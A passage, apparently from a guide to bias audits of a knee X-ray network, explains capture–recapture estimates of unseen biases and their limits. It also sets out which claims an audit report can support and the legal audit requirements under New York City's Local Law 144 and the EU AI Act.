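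An odds ratio of 1 means the two lists are independent, and the table above has an odds ratio of 6. An engineer who thinks the true odds ratio lies between 1 and 6 can report that between 4 and 24 biases remain unseen, before allowing for chance. Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number, but the range depends on her judgement, because the odds ratio cannot be calculated from the two lists without knowing the number of unseen biases.

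Methods that complement each other cause the opposite error. If one search is good at finding objects and the other at finding textures, few biases will be on both lists, so the estimate will be too high. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. The most useful combination of methods for finding biases may therefore give a poor estimate of how many there are.

A third search lets researchers check some of the dependence between the first two, which is why *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources. Using three searches still requires an assumption that the data cannot test. According to *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024), researchers commonly either measure everything that affects whether a case is found or assume that the most complex interaction between the lists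 is zero.

Small counts make the second choice fragile. In an illustration by Sun and colleagues, three samples catch 51 of 100 individuals, leaving 49 unseen. Only one individual is in all three samples. With the three-way interaction set to zero, the formula estimates 74 unseen. It would have estimated 148 if one more individual had been in all three samples. An audit that finds 16 biases would have even smaller counts.

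#### Biases that no search can find

Capture–recapture can estimate how many biases the searches missed by chance, but not how many they had no chance of finding. The usual model, as *Reducing effects of dispersal on the bias of 2-sample mark-recapture estimators* describes it for surveys of stream fish, requires every fish to have the same nonzero chance of capture. The estimate therefore leaves out any fish small enough to slip through every net.

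If every search lacks images that show a bias, or a word for it, none of them can find it. Adding 100 such biases to the example would leave the counts at 12, 10 and 6 and the estimate at 20. The engineer should therefore say which kinds of bias the estimate covers, such as "biases that people can see in these X-rays and describe". She can reduce the problem by using different images in each search and by allowing at least one search to return an unnamed pattern or a group of badly classified patients.

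### What the report may claim

The final report should make claims that the tests could have contradicted. The table's left column gives examples for the knee network, and its right column gives stronger claims that the same evidence does not support.

| Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|
| We detected no reliance on these 40 concepts in these 5,000 X-rays. | The network is unbiased. |
| Removing the tag changed none of the 300 outputs we tested. | The network never uses the tag. |
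| The ten clinical variables reproduce 80% of the outputs. | The network bases 80% of its decisions on clinical variables. |
| We found all 20 planted tags, so the miss rate for similar tags could be up to 14%. | The audit finds every bias. |
| Two searches found 16 visible biases, and their overlap suggests that others remain. | The audit found 80% of the biases. |

A report that an audit detected nothing is useful only if it includes what the audit could have detected. When 300 edits change no output, the formula for planted biases gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of similar X-rays whose output would change. With ten edits, the bound is 26%. The report should give this bound for each concept, because the audit may have barely tested the rare ones.

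Auditors should also state the network's version, the source of the images and the dates of the test in their claim, because the result may no longer apply if the developer retrains the network or the hospital buys a new scanner. They should list known gaps next to the main finding, since a reader who sees only "no bias detected" on the first page may never reach an appendix with 24 possible unseen biases.

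### Categories fixed by law

Some laws specify which categories an audit must cover. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor must at least compare selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Like other comparisons of outcomes, this calculation doesn't require a list of features. But the required categories do not include age or disability, so an audit could meet the law's minimum requirements without detecting that a tool disadvantages older applicants.

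Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act is more open, leaving providers to decide which features to examine instead of giving them a closed list. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for possible biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to identify relevant gaps in the data. However, a provider can examine a dataset carefully without finding out which of its patterns the trained model uses. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.
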